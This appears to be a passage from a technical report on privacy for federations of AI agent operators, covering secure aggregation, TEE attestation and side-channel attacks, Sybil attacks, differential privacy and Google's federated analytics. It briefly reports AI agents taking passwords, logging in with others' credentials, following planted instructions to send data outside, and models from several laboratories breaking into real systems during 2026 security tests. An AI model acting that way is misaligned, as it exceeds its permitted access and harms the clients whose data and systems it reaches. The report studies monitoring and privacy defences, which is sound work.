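If the law office's server fails before sending its number, the coordinator receives only 80 and 57. These add up to 37 modulo 100 instead of 12, because without the law office's number the masks 45 and 80 don't cancel.

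Participants prepare for this with secret sharing. Before sending any data, each one splits its private key into shares and distributes them, so that a fixed number of shares is enough to rebuild the key. Suppose the secret is 8 and any two of three shares should suffice. The owner takes a line with height 8 at zero and a random slope, say 3, and hands out its heights at 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 14 and 17. Any two of these points determine the line, and therefore the 8, but one point alone is consistent with any secret. Real schemes also use remainders, and they replace the line with a curve when rebuilding the key takes more than two shares. If the law office disappears, the other two operators send in their shares of its key. The coordinator rebuilds the key, recalculates the two masks and subtracts them, which gives 37 − 125 = −88, or 12 modulo 100.

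This repair can expose a participant's value. If the law office was only slow and its 84 arrives a minute later, the coordinator already knows both pairwise masks and can work out the 9. A malicious coordinator could do the same by falsely reporting a dropout. Bonawitz and colleagues therefore have every participant add a second mask of its own and distribute shares of that mask too. If the law office's second mask is 50, it sends 34 instead of 84, and removing the two pairwise masks leaves 59. For each participant, the others release their shares of its private key if it dropped out or their shares of its second mask if it finished, but never both.

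The participants publish keys, distribute shares, send masked data and release shares in four rounds of messages. Protecting against a malicious coordinator takes one more round, in which participants sign the list of those still present so that the coordinator cannot give them different lists.

Phones are poorly suited to the 2017 secure aggregation protocol because they are not always online. In an example from *Willow* (Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, 2024), phones become available at a rate of ten per second, so gathering 10,000 takes over 15 minutes, and by then the first ones may have gone offline. The work each phone had to do also grew with the size of the group, until *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues) greatly reduced it. A federation of ten operators whose servers are always online would have neither problem,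 so it could probably use the 2017 protocol as it is.

### One message and a small committee

Google announced a protocol in May 2026 that lets a phone send one message and disconnect. In the announcement, *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*, Gascón and Raykova (2026) write that Google had used two earlier generations of secure aggregation at scale, but that their use was limited because phones had to stay online for several rounds. The announcement gives no measurements and does not name the underlying paper. That paper is very likely *Willow*, which describes the same design and which Gascón and Raykova co-wrote.

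Participants no longer need partners. Each encrypts its number x with a fresh secret key k:

c = a·k + t·e + x

Here a is a public number, e is a small random error, and t is larger than any possible total. The example below uses a = 1,237 and t = 100.

| Operator | Count x | Key k | Error e | Encrypted count c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting firm | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2,579 |
| Travel agency | 7 | 3 | −1 | 3,618 |
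| Law office | 9 | −1 | 2 | −1,028 |
| Sum | 21 | 4 | 2 | 5,169 |

The coordinator adds the encrypted counts to get 5,169. Once it learns that the keys add up to 4, it can calculate 5,169 − 4 × 1,237 = 221, which leaves a remainder of 21 when divided by 100. It never needs an individual key. A dropout requires no repair, because no other participant's message depends on the missing one.

With numbers this small, anyone could guess the keys. Willow instead uses polynomials with thousands of coefficients as keys, and its security depends on the assumption that nobody can efficiently recover such a key from the encrypted data. A short key can also protect a very long update.

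The coordinator learns the sum of the keys from a committee. Each participant encrypts its key so that only the committee can decrypt it, and includes the encrypted key in the same message. The coordinator can add the encrypted keys without decrypting them, and the committee then decrypts only the total. Each committee member holds part of the decryption key, and individual contributions stay private as long as a majority of members are honest. In Google's version, phones occasionally serve on these small committees and help decrypt only a total that already contains random noise.

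A participant working with the coordinator could still cheat. Suppose the law office copies the accounting firm's encrypted key and submits its negative. The keys then add up to 2 + 3 − 2 = 3, which is the travel agency's key, so the coordinator can decrypt the agency's message: 3,618 − 3 × 1,237 = −93, or 7 modulo 100. Willow prevents this by requiring a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a participant knows the key it encrypted without revealing the key. *WillowFold* (Hafezi, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2026) identifies a gap in the original security argument and shows that ruling out the attack requires a stronger kind of proof.

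A malicious coordinator might also ask the committee to open one participant's key instead of the total. A group of verifiers therefore checks that the total contains contributions from different participants, each counted once.

These proofs take up most of the computing time. Bell-Clark and colleagues measured 494 KB of upload and 8.5 milliseconds of encryption for a participant that contributes 100,000 numbers. Producing the proof takes up to 1.8 seconds, and checking it takes the coordinator up to 0.41 seconds. Checking the proofs of a million participants takes about 113 processor-hours, which cost less than 50 cents at the cloud prices they used. An earlier protocol, Flamingo, needs less than a hundredth of this time per participant but must fix the membership of each round in advance.

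Verification was also a bottleneck for the committee, whose total work grows in proportion to the number of participants. Hafezi and colleagues replaced most of this verification with a single proof of less than 60 KB, which covers eight million participants and takes under a second to check.

Willow's committee still has to do the work that the phones no longer do. *DisAgg* (2026), which presents a competing protocol, counts two rounds of setup and two of decryption for committee members. *OPA* (2024), which presents another competitor, objects that the coordinator learns the secret key of any member that drops out, and questions how well Willow suits repeated rounds. A weakness with repeated rounds would matter for a detector that takes 40 rounds to train, but less for a weekly count.

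### How a TEE proves what it runs

Google's new system runs this protocol inside a TEE. The two main TEE technologies, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, each protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. *SNPGuard* (2024) explains that AMD's processor encrypts each protected machine's data with a separate key before writing it to memory. The server's owner can start or stop the machine but shouldn't be able to read its contents.

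An operator connecting over a network can't see any of this, so it relies on remote attestation. If the accounting firm sends an update to a TEE, the process has five steps.

| Step | What happens | What the firm has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Publish | The coordinator publishes the program's source code. Anyone can compile it and calculate its fingerprint, a short code that changes if the program does | Someone competent has read the source code |
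| Measure | When the protected machine starts, the processor calculates the fingerprint of the software loaded into it | The chip and its firmware work correctly |
| Sign | The processor signs a report containing the fingerprint and a public encryption key from the protected machine | Nobody has stolen the chip's signing key |
| Check | The firm's software verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the published one | The chip maker vouches only for genuine chips |
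| Send | The firm encrypts its update with the public key in the report | The program does not leak data while it runs |

Attestation identifies a program but does not show that it is safe. If the published code copies every update to the coordinator, the attestation report will still be valid.

Google's production system relies on outsiders to inspect the server's source code, because phones can't do it. According to Cheu and colleagues, a phone accepts the server's software only if its fingerprint appears in a public log. Google therefore cannot secretly give one phone different software from everyone else's, and any outsider can trace the fingerprints back to the source code. The phone uses attestation to check only a key service, which checks the other programs on its behalf. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the company running the service do not collude.

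The coordinator can also ask operators to prove, through attestation, that they run approved training code. Kale makes attestation optional but recommends that the federation decide in advance what evidence it requires, who checks it and how the result affects an operator's right to take part.

### Leaks from protected hardware

Programs can leak data through side channels, such as how long a calculation takes or which parts of memory it uses. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) points out that attestation does not limit these leaks.

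*OTRO* (2026) describes an attack called TDXRay, which recovered users' prompts with over 90% similarity from a protected Intel machine while all its memory remained encrypted. Before a language model can process text, a program called a tokenizer looks up pieces of the text in a table. The server's owner can't read the table's contents but can observe which 64-byte blocks of memory the program accesses. The attackers submitted their own prompts to learn where each entry was stored, then reconstructed other people's prompts from the sequence of lookups.

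This attack matters to an operator that sends its traces to a judge model in somebody else's TEE. It should threaten secure aggregation much less, because a program that adds lists of numbers can access the same memory locations in the same order whatever the numbers are.

Attacks on memory hardware or signing keys threaten the protections that secure hardware provides. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) confirms that researchers broke the confidentiality of encrypted data by tapping the connection between a server's processor and memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. On Intel machines, the researchers also extracted attestation keys, which let them run programs outside the protected area and still pass attestation checks. AMD plans no fix because it considers physical attacks out of scope, although *SNPGuard* describes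 AMD's SEV-SNP as protecting against attackers with physical access.

This exclusion is serious for a federation because a coordinator that owns the server has physical access to it, and the coordinator is the party that the TEE is supposed to keep out. Renting the protected machine from an independent cloud provider would help, as long as the provider does not collude with the coordinator. Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that extracts the secret behind the attestation key of AMD's EPYC Milan server processors.

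### Combining hardware and cryptography

Gascón and Raykova expect researchers to keep finding side channels, so they argue for several layers of protection. In their system, phones encrypt their contributions with the one-message protocol before the contributions reach the TEE. An attacker who reads the TEE's memory should find only encrypted contributions and the noised total. The hardware in turn compensates for some weaknesses of the cryptography. To misuse the committee, a coordinator would have to run a different program, which attestation should expose.

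The combination supports only sums so far. A TEE alone can run any program, including a language model that reads and classifies a trace, but the trace must be readable inside the TEE. On suitable hardware, a TEE hardly slows a model down. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) cites an overhead of 4% to 8% for one Nvidia GPU under specific workloads. A protected machine without a GPU is much slower. In *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX*, an eight-billion-parameter model took 11 seconds per request on a CPU and 0.4 seconds on a protected GPU.

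A federation of companies may not need both layers. The operators could serve as the committee themselves and verify the coordinator's totals. But with four operators, an honest majority means at most one can be dishonest.

### What the total still reveals

A sum can reveal private information even when the individual contributions are hidden. The attack by Shrikanth and colleagues recovered other participants' text from the average alone. Simple counts can also reveal individual contributions. If the total number of unsafe traces is zero, everyone knows that each operator had none. If the total is 12 in the week before the law office joins and 21 in the week after, and the other operators' counts haven't changed, the law office had 9. Kale therefore advises against publishing per-round figures that outsiders could compare in this way.

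Small groups are the most exposed. In a group of two, either operator can find the other's number by subtracting its own from the total. In a group of three, two operators can do the same to the third if they cooperate. No cryptography can prevent this, because the operators already know their own contributions.

A malicious coordinator can create this situation deliberately by grouping the accounting firm with many fake participants, which is known as a Sybil attack. The attack requires no flaw in the encryption, and a TEE would correctly report that it had run the approved program. Fake participants could also make up a majority of the committee if the coordinator controls who serves on it.

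### Keeping fake participants out

A minimum group size protects against accidents, such as a round in which only two operators respond, but a coordinator with enough fake accounts can meet any minimum. Kale says that the coordinator should delay or cancel a round that falls short, and never lower the minimum to complete it. Kale's example uses a minimum of 25, which many federations of companies could not reach.

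Verifiable selection takes the choice of participants away from the coordinator. The coordinator could commit to a random seed in advance, and everyone could check afterwards that the seed produced the published group. How well this works depends on how many accounts are fake. Suppose, as in another of Kale's examples, that each round draws 25 of 250 accounts at random, and that the accounting firm is among those drawn. If 125 of the other 249 accounts are fake, the chance that all 24 of the firm's partners are fake is about one in 50 million. If 225 are fake, the chance is about one in 13, and a firm selected ten times would have a better than even chance of being isolated at least once.

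Random selection therefore needs identity checks. Bonawitz and colleagues have participants register their keys with a trusted public directory, which prevents a coordinator from inventing participants. Registration is difficult with millions of anonymous phones, and Willow deliberately does without it for ordinary participants. Companies are much easier to identify because they have registration numbers and sign contracts, but the federation must still decide whether five subsidiaries of one group count as five participants. Operators should also be able to see who took part with them, so that they notice if they are repeatedly placed in small or unusual groups.

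Noise can help protect the firm's contribution even if every other participant is fake. If the total contains a random error of a few units, the coordinator can subtract the 24 known contributions and still get only an approximate value for the firm's. This protection is weaker if participants add the noise themselves, because the fake ones can leave theirs out. If 25 participants are each meant to add independent noise with an equal share of the variance, but only the firm does, the noise in the total has 1/25 of the intended variance and therefore a fifth of the intended standard deviation.

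The firm could add more noise itself, but if every honest operator did so, ordinary totals would be much less accurate. Alternatively, a party that the coordinator does not control could add all the noise once. In the system of Cheu and colleagues, an attested program does this, so phones can check before uploading that the noise will be added. Bell-Clark and colleagues suggest that committee members could add it and the verifiers could check that they did. Each member would then have to send as many numbers as an ordinary participant, which gives up one of Willow's advantages.

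According to a summary of the rival protocol TACITA published by the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR, 2025), Willow and OPA both let the coordinator manipulate which contributions it adds up, so they can offer at best the statistical protection of noise. TACITA prevents this manipulation, but *DisAgg* describes it as requiring substantial computation and communication. Preventing the manipulation also would not stop a coordinator whose fake participants follow the protocol correctly. To protect against such a coordinator, operators still need strict identity checks or noise. Secure aggregation makes the identity checks more important because it also hides doctored updates from inspection.

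## Differential privacy and the rare incidents it hides

Random noise can protect the accounting firm even if every other participant in its group is fake. Differential privacy (DP) measures that protection, so the operators can decide how much noise is enough. It compares what a computation would release with and without one participant's data. If the results are nearly the same, nobody can learn much about that participant from them.

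### What DP guarantees

A DP guarantee protects a particular privacy unit, such as a record, a user or a whole organisation. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one unit, and let M be a computation that includes random noise. M satisfies (ε, δ)-DP if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Epsilon (ε) limits how much one unit's data can change the probability of any result. At ε = 1, the data can multiply that probability by at most e^ε, or about 2.7, so a result that has a 10% chance of appearing without a firm's data has at most a 27% chance with it. Delta (δ) is a small amount by which the probability may exceed that limit. It should be well below one divided by the number of units. Otherwise a program could publish the full record of one random user out of a million and still satisfy the formula, with ε = 0 and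 a δ of one in a million.

The formula also limits what an attacker can conclude. Suppose the attacker suspects that the firm's data went into a result. Leaving δ aside, seeing the result can raise that suspicion only this far:

| ε | From 50% to at most | From 1% to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 1.1% |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95% | 17% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

According to *Bounding Training Data Reconstruction in DP-SGD* (Hayes, Mahloujifar and Balle, 2023), hiding whether somebody's data was used requires an ε of about 1. At an ε of 10, the guarantee is almost useless for that purpose, though it may still prevent other attacks.

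DP does not stop people from drawing general conclusions. If the published figures show that bookkeeping agents often search for passwords, the firm's clients may worry about its agents, but they would worry just as much if the firm had not contributed its data. DP also covers only the released results, so whoever adds the noise may still see the raw data. The protection is weaker for anyone whose data is spread over several units. If ε is 1 for each record, the guarantee for a patient who appears in 30 records weakens to ε = 30.

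### Where to add the noise

Suppose that last week 20 of a million users had an agent that logged in with someone else's credential, and a coordinator wants to publish this count at ε = 1.

In local DP, each participant adds noise before sending anything. In one method, randomised response, each user's device answers truthfully with a probability of 73% and gives the opposite answer otherwise, so a "yes" proves nothing about that user. But the coordinator would receive about 268,940 false "yes" answers even in a week without incidents. The 20 real incidents raise the expected total by nine, while chance typically moves it by about 440. After correction for the false answers, the estimated number of incidents has a standard error of about 960, so it could easily be 700 or minus 500.

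In central DP, a trusted component counts the 20 incidents exactly and then adds noise once. One user can change the count by at most one, so noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε is enough. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of 1.4, and the published count is within three of the true count 95% of the time.

Distributed DP achieves about the same accuracy without a trusted party to do the counting. Each device adds a small share of the noise, and secure aggregation reveals only the total, which includes the full amount of noise required.

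| Model | Who could see a user's true answer | Standard error, 10,000 users | Standard error, a million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Nobody else | 96 | 960 |
| Central | The component that adds the noise | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Distributed | Nobody else, if secure aggregation works and enough participants add their shares | About 1.4 | About 1.4 |

Google's production system uses central DP and does the counting inside a TEE. As Cheu and colleagues explain, every upload carries a policy that fixes ε and δ and limits how often the system may use the upload.

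Agent operators need less noise overall than phones do, because each operator holds many users' data and can add noise once to their combined count. If 20 operators each add Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 to their count before sending it, the total has a standard error of 6.3 (1.4 times the square root of 20). This protects individual users without a trusted counter, but 6.3 is still a large error when the true total is 20.

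### Noise in a shared detector

Unlike a count, an update has no natural limit on how much one participant can change it, so participants first have to set one. They calculate the update's length as a vector and, if it exceeds an agreed bound, scale it down to that bound. For example, an update of (3, 4) has a length of 5. If the bound is 1, the participant divides both numbers by 5 and sends (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1.

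After this step, called clipping, Gaussian noise is added to every parameter in the sum. Its standard deviation is the clipping bound times a number called the noise multiplier. Hayes and colleagues describe DP-SGD, the version for single records, which clips the gradient of each training example. To protect whole organisations, a federation clips each organisation's entire update instead.

Clipping alone does not protect privacy. If it halves every gradient in the earlier gradient inversion example, dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient still recovers the trace's exact features. *Local Differential Privacy is Not Enough* (2025) presents an attack that cancels the effect of clipping when weights and biases share one bound, and suggests giving them different bounds.

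If participants add noise to both of an adapter's matrices, their product contains one matrix's noise multiplied by the other's, and Kale warns that this can amplify the noise. Training only one of the two matrices avoids the problem.

### Counting the cost of many rounds

Each release weakens the privacy guarantee. In the simplest accounting, the epsilons add up, so 100 rounds at ε = 1 would give a total ε of 100. Tighter methods take into account that noise from different rounds is independent and that most participants sit out most rounds. Under these methods, the total ε grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, so running four times as many rounds roughly doubles it.

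Kale works through an example with 250 organisations, of which 25 take part in each of 100 rounds. The organisation is the privacy unit and δ is one in a million. The last column is calculated from the formula above, again ignoring δ.

| Noise multiplier | ε after 100 rounds | A suspicion of 50% can rise to at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 7.5 | 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 98.8% |
| 2.0 | 2.9 | 95% |

According to Kale, a noise multiplier of 1.1 is common for one-off training, but over 100 rounds it results in a privacy loss more than twice a budget of ε = 3. Kale's draft requires training to stop when the budget runs out, unless the federation reauthorises the task.

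These figures also assume that an attacker doesn't know which organisations took part in which round. The coordinator normally knows this, and operators may want the lists published so that they can spot suspicious groups. At a multiplier of 2.0, an organisation that took part in ten of the 100 rounds has an ε of about 8 against an attacker who has the lists, rather than 2.9. Publishing the lists therefore helps protect operators from a manipulative coordinator but weakens their DP guarantee. A federation should account for this when it calculates its privacy budget.

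Sampling doesn't improve privacy in a small federation, because every operator takes part in every round. Four operators that train for FGLGuard's 40 rounds with a noise multiplier of 2.0 get an ε of about 19. They would need a multiplier of about 10 to reduce ε to 2.9.

### Why small federations suffer most

The amount of noise required does not depend on the number of participants, so averaging over a larger group dilutes it. Suppose the noise multiplier is 2.0, the clipping bound is 1 and the detector has 500,000 parameters, about as many as FGLGuard's. The noise added to the sum of the updates has a standard deviation of 2 for each parameter, so the noise vector has a length of about 2 × √500,000, or 1,414. The coordinator divides the sum, including the noise, by the number of participants. The average of the clipped updates has a length of at most 1, because clipping limits each update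 to that length.

| Participants in a round | Length of the noise in the average | Greatest possible length of the real update |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 354 | 1 |
| 25 | 57 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1.4 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.14 | 1 |

To keep ε at 2.9 with 10,000 participants per round, the federation would need 100,000 members, so that each still takes part in only a tenth of the rounds. A federation of phones can reach that size, but a federation of companies that run agents cannot.

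The comparison overstates the effect of the noise, because the noise spreads over half a million directions, most of which barely affect the detector's scores. With 25 participants, the noise along the direction of the real update has a standard deviation of only 0.08. Over many rounds, updates that point the same way add up while the noise partly cancels, so after 100 rounds a steady signal is 100 times as long but the noise is only ten times as long.

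On the other hand, the real update may be much shorter than 1, because updates from operators with different data partly cancel out. Yu and colleagues did not train FGLGuard with DP, so nobody knows how much accuracy it would lose. Kale expects that protecting whole organisations with a noise multiplier of 2.0 may give poor results for large updates, and recommends adapters partly for this reason. But even the small adapters that Franklin measured have about two million parameters, four times as many as FGLGuard. Logistic regression on 1,536 text features would suit a small federation better, because with 25 participants the noise in its average update has a length of about 3, compared with 57 for FGLGuard.

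### Does the noise stop reconstruction?

Reconstructing a trace takes much more information than finding out whether the firm used it. *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* (2022) proves that, when δ is zero, an attacker's chance of reconstructing a trace is at most e^ε times the chance of guessing it without seeing the result. If the trace contains a random six-digit code, a blind guess at the code succeeds one time in a million, so the attacker's chance is at most 55 in a million at ε = 4 and 2.2% at ε = 10. A federation that needs to prevent reconstruction but not membership inference can therefore use a larger ε and keep more accuracy.

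Hayes and colleagues measured how DP affects accuracy by training only the last layer of a pretrained network to classify small photographs, with the single image as the privacy unit. The network reached 93.9% accuracy without DP, 91.3% at ε = 100, 89.1% at ε = 10 and 61.9% at ε = 1. An attack that used every noisy gradient but no prior information about the image began to work well on such photographs only at an ε somewhere between 1,000 and 10,000. *Reconciling AI Performance and Data Reconstruction Resilience for Medical Imaging* (2023) likewise concludes that models can keep excellent diagnostic performance and still resist reconstruction.

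Attackers do better when they have a shortlist of candidates. In another experiment by Hayes and colleagues, the attacker knew all the training data except one image and had ten candidates for that image, so a blind guess would succeed 10% of the time. At ε = 4, the attack succeeded about 15% of the time when each training step used 1% of the data and about 32% when it used nearly all of it, so epsilon alone does not determine the protection. Small federations, whose members take part in every round, resemble the second case.

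Many practical tests use much less noise than a meaningful ε requires. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) tests five attacks on an image classifier and scores each reconstruction by its similarity to the original, where 1 means identical.

| Defence | Classifier's accuracy | Similarity, CI-Net attack | Average over five attacks |
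|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 87.1% | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Noise of 0.004 | 85.1% | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| NODE, Ren and Zhang's own method | 90.3% | 0.24 | 0.10 |

The smaller amount of noise lowered accuracy by four percentage points and hardly hindered CI-Net, the strongest attack. The larger amount gave much better protection but lowered accuracy by another two points. Chest X-rays showed the same pattern. Ren and Zhang chose a type of network that is unusually easy to attack, so both amounts might protect other networks better. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* concludes that a curious coordinator is unlikely to reconstruct images from modern, well-optimised networks.

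NODE adds noise only at right angles to the true gradient, which preserves the direction of training. It can't have the same DP budget as ordinary noise, although Ren and Zhang argue that it does under certain conditions. An attacker who knows the rest of the batch and has a guess at the missing example can calculate the gradient that this guess would produce. If the guess is correct, the noise is at an exact right angle to that gradient, and a wrong guess almost never passes this check. NODE may well defeat the five attacks, but an attacker who tests guesses can still confirm the right one, which DP would prevent.

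For text, Feng and colleagues used the highest noise level that an earlier study had found acceptable for accuracy. This noise mostly stopped the early text attacks but not GRAB, a newer one. The researchers could not test DAGER because its software failed when they added noise. The loss of accuracy varied widely. On film reviews, one language model's accuracy fell from 92% to 56%, which is close to guessing, while another's fell only from 91% to 88%.

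These failures are consistent with the theorem, which guarantees little when ε is in the hundreds. They show that "we add noise" is a privacy claim only if the operators also state ε, δ and the privacy unit. Kale's draft describes DP as a measured reduction in risk and warns that, at privacy budgets that leave the model usable, it protects deep models less than shallow ones.

### Protecting a record, a user or an organisation

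The choice of privacy unit can matter more than the choice of ε. Protecting single records requires the least noise but gives the least protection to people who appear often. An administrator's password might occur in hundreds of the firm's traces, and a guarantee for one trace would do almost nothing to protect it. Google's system currently protects each upload, so a person who uploads data every week has a separate guarantee for each week. Cheu and colleagues plan to let analysts choose broader units, such as everything one user contributes in a week.

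For organisations, Kale considers the user or the organisation a better unit of protection than the record. Protecting the whole organisation also hides its incident rate, but usually requires more noise. Suppose 20 operators together have nine incidents in a year, roughly the number expected in the earlier example, and publish a yearly figure at ε = 1.

| Privacy unit | Published figure | True value | Standard deviation of the noise |
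|---|---|---|---|
| User, counted at most once | Users affected | 9 | 1.4 |
| Organisation, with up to 50 incidents each | Incidents | 9 | 71 |
| Organisation, counted at most once | Organisations affected | About 7 | 1.4 |

A small federation can therefore protect whole organisations and still get a useful result by counting how many members have seen a given kind of incident, but not by counting how many times it has happened.

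In published results, protecting an organisation also protects the individual users within it, despite Kale's concern that this protection may be too coarse. If removing all of the firm's data hardly changes the result, removing one client's data cannot change it much either. The exception is a person whose data several organisations hold. If Rosa Lindqvist appears in the traces of both the accounting firm and the travel agency, her guarantee weakens to twice the stated ε. DP also doesn't protect her from the firm itself, which already has her data.

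### Incidents that nobody foresaw

Even with good accuracy, a system can publish counts only for the types of incident that analysts list in advance. If they list "login with another person's credential", the system can publish a noisy count for it, whether the true number is 20 or zero. But long lists create false alarms. With 1,000 listed types that never occurred and a noise scale of 1, about 25 would show a count of three or more by chance.

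Types that nobody listed are harder, because publishing a new type's name would reveal that at least one user had such an incident. The usual remedy is to collect the types from the data, add noise to each count and publish only those above a threshold. The threshold must be high enough that a type with a single user passes it with a probability of at most δ. If each user contributes to one type and the noise is Laplace noise, it is

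1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

At ε = 1 and a δ of one in a million, this comes to about 14 users.

| Users affected | Chance of publication at ε = 1 (threshold 14.1) | Chance at ε = 3 (threshold 5.4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 5 | 0.005% | 16% |
| 10 | 0.8% | Over 99.9% |
| 14 | 44% | Over 99.9% |
| 20 | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

With a million users, δ should be smaller. If δ is one in a billion, the threshold for ε = 1 rises to 21 users, so the 20 incidents from the first example would probably stay hidden.

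If the organisation is the unit of privacy, 14 organisations must have had the same kind of incident before the others hear of it. In 2026, models from four AI laboratories broke into real systems during security tests. At ε = 1, a federation with this threshold would have had about a 1 in 50,000 chance of publishing that new type of incident. Most federations of operators would be so small that more than half of their members would have to experience an unforeseen type of incident before the federation could publish it.

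A simpler rule, known as k-anonymity, would add no noise and publish any incident type that at least k participants report, where k could be as low as three. Cheu and colleagues plan to offer it only to customers who trust the system's operator, because a dishonest operator could fill a group with fabricated reports.

*A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports the same limitation with free text. The system groups similar conversations, counts keywords in each group, and adds noise. It passes only keywords common to several users to a language model, which describes the group without seeing the conversations. With a smaller ε, the system found fewer and vaguer groups and covered fewer topics. In one comparison, language-model judges preferred its descriptions to those of a non-private system up to 70% of the time, perhaps because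 common keywords produce concise summaries. But a safety team would care most about the unusual conversations that such summaries leave out.

The privacy gain was also hard to see in Knop and Liu's test. An attack designed to detect whether a sensitive conversation was in the data scored an AUROC of 0.53 against the private system and 0.58 against the other one. This is weak evidence for either system, since a better attack might have separated them more clearly.

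Reporting more often adds more noise to each count. A federation with a yearly privacy budget of ε = 1 could publish one annual count with an error of 1.4. If it publishes weekly counts instead, and the same users may appear every week, simple accounting gives each count a budget of 1/52, and the error rises to 74. Better schemes exist for running totals, but they don't eliminate the tradeoff between frequency and precision.

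DP also limits what a shared detector can learn from rare cases. Suppose only the law office has seen a certain attack, and a detector trained without its traces has a 5% chance of catching that attack. If the federation protects whole organisations at ε = 1, including those traces can raise the chance to at most 14% (again ignoring δ), however good the training method is. A larger ε raises this limit, but the detector then reveals more about the law office.

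### Who was responsible

A safety team that finds 20 break-ins will want to know which agents and customers were involved. DP is designed to hide this, because a result that reliably identified one user would depend heavily on that user's data. If the privacy unit is the user, the federation can still publish a separate count for each operator, with noise of 1.4 in each, and find the operator with the most affected users. It cannot do this if the privacy unit is the organisation.

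Limits on how much each user can contribute make a persistent offender hard to spot. If each user counts once, a user who tries to misuse an agent 5,000 times looks the same as one who tries once. Google's system can set these limits automatically, near the 83rd percentile of users' contributions, which suits typical use but cuts off extreme values.

### Other ways to catch rare incidents

Operators don't need DP to act on their own traces. The firm can run the shared detector on its records, open the flagged run and see that its agent took a password from a shared drive. It can then change the password, restrict the agent and tell the clinic. Running the finished detector uses no more of the privacy budget, because the DP guarantee holds whatever anyone does with a released result. Operators learn from the shared figures which problems are common, and each investigates its own cases in full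 detail. This works for incidents that a detector or an employee can recognise, but not for those that look harmless until someone compares several companies' logs.

A federation can set up a separate reporting route for serious incidents. A staff member reads the trace, removes private details and sends a report that names the operator and the affected system. Irregular did something similar when it notified the laboratories of the incidents in its security tests. DP doesn't protect such a report, because the report reveals the incident on purpose. Its privacy depends instead on careful editing and on agreements about who may read it. The reporting route also depends on someone noticing the incident and being willing to report it.

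Operators can also look for matches between their records without showing each other the records. Suppose the travel agency and the law office each keep a list of the outside addresses where planted instructions told their agents to send data. They first use the same public rule to turn each address into a number. In this small example, one address becomes 3, and every calculation uses only the remainder after division by 23.

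| Step | Travel agency's copy | Law office's copy |
|---|---|---|
| The owner raises 3 to its own secret power (5 for the agency, 7 for the law office) | 13 | 2 |
| The other operator raises the result to its secret power | 9 | 9 |

The two results match because the order of the powers doesn't matter, so both operators know that they share this address. An address on only one list would produce a number with no match. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work out the secret powers, and the operators learn nothing about addresses that don't match.

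This kind of matching can connect as few as two cases, far below the DP threshold, and both operators learn whom to call. It might have helped in 2026, when incidents at several laboratories came from one test scenario that pointed to the same real domain. The laboratories would have had to think of comparing the outside domains their models had contacted. But a dishonest operator could fill its list with guesses, such as the domains of a competitor's likely clients, and learn which ones are on the competitor's list. The method also finds only exact matches, so an attacker could evade it by putting a different address in every planted document.

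## Federated analytics of AI use in production

Google runs the best-documented production system that combines secure hardware with differential privacy. *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced the system's first deployment, for a phone keyboard, in March 2025. In October, Cheu and colleagues described a version in which a language model reads people's transcripts before the system counts anything. None of the reported uses involves agents, but an agent's traces could go through the same steps.

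### From a voice note to a published count

Google's Recorder app transcribes speech on Pixel phones. Tandon's June 2026 talk, *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use*, gives the example of a user who dictates a reminder to call an insurance office. The reminder contains a client's name, policy number and home address, but Google only wants to know how many people use the app for reminders.

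| Step | What happens | Where the note is readable |
|---|---|---|
| Check | The phone fetches an encryption key and verifies that the key service runs published code | On the phone |
| Upload | The phone encrypts the note, attaches an access policy listing the programs that may process it, and sends both to Google | On the phone |
| Unlock | A program on Google's servers requests the decryption key. The key service releases it only if the policy lists that program and the program runs in a TEE | On the phone |
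| Classify | Gemma, an open Google language model, reads the note and assigns it to the category "Reminder" | Inside the TEE |
| Count | Further programs limit what each upload can add, total the categories, add noise and drop the smallest ones | Nowhere outside the TEE |
| Release | The key service records that these uploads have been used, then unlocks the totals for the analyst | Nowhere outside the TEE |

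The phone can go offline after the upload because the key service checks the other programs for it. Gemma processes one upload at a time, and the system resets its working memory after each, so one person's note can't influence how Gemma classifies the next.

Without the record of used uploads, Google could run the same count 100 times and average the results, which would cut the noise to a tenth. The key service stores this record in the same database as the keys and copies it across several protected machines, so neither is lost if one machine fails. If Google restarted all the machines to erase the record, it would also destroy the keys and could no longer read the uploads.

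The keys expire after a set time, but outsiders can't verify that this happens on schedule, because the key service has no trusted clock and relies on the time that Google's servers report. Google has a reason to report the time accurately, because phones reject the new keys and stop uploading if the clock is far off in either direction.

### What outsiders can verify

Phones look up the fingerprint of the key service's software in a transparency log, a public list that nobody can secretly edit. Google uses a log called Rekor, where it also publishes the fingerprint of every access policy. The log arranges its entries in a tree of fingerprints, so a phone can confirm that an entry is there without downloading the whole list. In a log with a million entries, the phone needs only about 20 fingerprints to do this.

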